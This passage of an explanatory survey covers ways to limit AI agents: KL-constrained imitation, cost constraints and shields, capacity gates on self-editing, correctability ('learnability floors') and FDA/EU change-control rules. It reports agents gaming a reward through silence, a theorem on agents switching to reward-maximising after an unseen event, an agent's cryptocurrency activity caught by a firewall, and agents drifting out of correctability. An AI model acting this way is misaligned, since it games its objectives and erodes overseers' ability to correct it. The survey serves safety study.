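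Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about people and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Every hypothesis about how people behave has a variant in which they behave that way until some event first happens, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Until the event happens, both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. If the variant takes 20 more bits to write down, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward, while diverging from the imitator by a total of about 14 nats.

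That penalty doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved. More training data helps very little, because some simple events will always be missing from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex extremely slowly.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher and earned reward when a student, also played by Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. The software limited each conversation to a total of 10 or 20 nats. The agents learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the allowance. After those, the starting model was itself more likely to stay silent, so further silence used almost none of it. In comparisons of the conversations,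 GPT-3.5 judged the starting model's teaching better than that of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time, and better than that of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

The agents were at least as silent in longer conversations, even though the same total allowance came to less per token. Designers should therefore watch the total, because even a small average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

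The experiment supports the claim that a policy can, with little KL divergence, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't test the theorem, since nobody can build the ideal imitator and these agents were too weak to do anything dangerous. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks a person for help when the hypotheses disagree. If the truth is among those hypotheses, a KL limit measured against this imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the people themselves. They could not test the idea because they had no practical way to compute such an imitator.

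### Forbidding particular actions

Designers who know what they want to prevent can forbid it directly. In constrained reinforcement learning, they define a cost, such as one point for each overturned flowerpot, and train the agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost below a budget. A common method is to subtract the cost s, multiplied by a weight C, from the reward. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training for language models, gives the best policy when there is also a KL penalty:

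π(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp( (r(y) − C · s(y)) / β ).

With C = 1 and β = 0.1, a harmful answer with a cost of 1 becomes about 22,000 times rarer compared with a harmless answer that earns the same reward. If the harmful answer earns 0.9 more reward, it becomes only 2.7 times rarer. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the cost unless designers raise C.

A firmer limit is a shield, a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and substitutes a safe one where necessary. It has to intervene early, because a robot moving at full speed may be unable to stop when it is 5 centimetres from a flowerpot. The shield therefore needs a model of the robot and its surroundings that predicts which actions would make a forbidden outcome unavoidable. If the model and the sensors are accurate, the shield is guaranteed to prevent those outcomes, whatever the agent has learned.

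Constraints and shields both require someone to specify what is forbidden, so they help least against behaviour that nobody thought of. A robot that can't touch flowerpots may start collecting ash from the fireplace. Listing the permitted actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because those actions can combine in unforeseen ways. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers surfed on boxes using only permitted actions, moving and gripping.

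Limits on what an agent can access work better than limits on what it can do. The firewall exposed ROME's activity by flagging network traffic that broke the general security policy, so it didn't need a rule about cryptocurrency. But such limits can also block useful work, and they fail if someone sets them up wrongly, as when a contractor connected Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises to the internet.

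### Limiting what the learner can become

An agent that edits itself may change the kind of model it uses as well as its behaviour. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when such an agent can still learn reliably from examples. The answer depends on capacity. They measure this by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For example, a polynomial of degree d can divide d + 1 points on a line into any two groups. If a family can fit any labels on 1,000 examples, a perfect fit to those examples is no evidence that the model will be right about the next one.

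Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a learning guarantee covering every possible source of data if and only if all the models it could reach, taken together, have bounded capacity. Limiting the capacity of each model separately is not enough, because an agent that can choose among all possible fixed rules after seeing the data can fit anything, even though each rule has no flexibility on its own.

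They propose accepting an edit only if it passes two gates:

- The error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is a required improvement.
- The new model belongs to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a capacity of at most K.

With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 edits.

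The guarantee requires each edit to pass a very demanding test. The allowance ε grows roughly as √(K/n), where K is the capacity and n is the number of validation examples. Taking the unknown constant as 1, a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples give an ε of about 0.1, so an edit would have to cut the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. Large neural networks have far greater capacity, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they often learn far better than these worst-case bounds predict. An agent may therefore keep learning even without the guarantee.

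Like the guarantees for other acceptance tests, this one assumes that the source of data doesn't change and that the agent can't rewrite the gates. It also concerns accuracy, not harm, so a small family of models could still contain one that accurately predicts how much soil each flowerpot holds.

### Keeping the agent correctable

In a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same three researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) ask for a different kind of limit. They argue that safety tests examine an agent's current behaviour, while a self-modifying agent may lose the ability to learn from future corrections. They call an agent teachable if, after any sequence of permitted edits, it can still take in new human information and apply it generally. An agent might lose this ability without aiming to resist correction. If it repeatedly edits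 its update rule to give more weight to task reward and less to human feedback, it may keep passing its tests while each correction changes it less.

Their evidence is a small synthetic study. They trained one version of a classifier up to a fixed total of step sizes and let another continue well past that point, then gave both the same corrective training. The figures after the ± signs show the reported spread.

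| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Trained past it |
|---|---|---|
| Total of step sizes | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy gained from correction, in points | 0.50 ± 0.39 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the gain from correction fell by about 12%. The direction fits the theory, but the difference is 0.06 percentage points, much smaller than the spread. The classifier also only trained for longer and did not edit itself. Wang and colleagues describe the study as a toy illustration, and it is weak evidence about self-modifying agents.

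Wang and colleagues' main proposal is a "learnability floor", an acceptance test that rejects any edit which makes the agent too hard to correct. Auditors would measure this by giving the agent a fixed batch of corrections and checking how far its behaviour changed, or by asking it to unlearn something within a fixed number of examples. Designers would also reserve some adjustable parameters for corrections, so that ordinary training could not use them up. The researchers accept that this may reduce performance. They did not test any of these proposals on a self-modifying agent, and they leave open where the floor should be.

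Making an agent easy to correct may also make it easy to lead into unsafe behaviour. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a few misleading memories were enough to make agents behave unsafely. Designers would also have to control who can use the channel for corrections.

### Declaring changes in advance

Some regulators already deal with products that change after approval. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on using them for AI. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for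 each one.

Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A provider must check that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must repeat this conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

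The American rule is already in use. The European Act originally set starting dates of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

Neither rule automatically bans a system that learns something outside its plan. In the United States, the manufacturer must follow the ordinary rules for device changes, which generally require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In the European Union, an unplanned change requires a new assessment if it affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

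A planned change can also produce unforeseen behaviour. Suppose a plan allows a program that reads X-rays to retrain every three months, provided it still detects at least 90% of tumours in a test set. After one update, the program starts relying on a mark that a particular hospital's scanner leaves on its images. It passes the test, and the manufacturer has followed the plan, so the American rule would probably not require a new submission. The European exemption arguably wouldn't cover this reliance on the mark, since the provider never determined it in advance, but whether the program needed a new assessment would still depend on how the change affected its compliance or purpose. In either case, someone would first have to discover that the program was using the mark.
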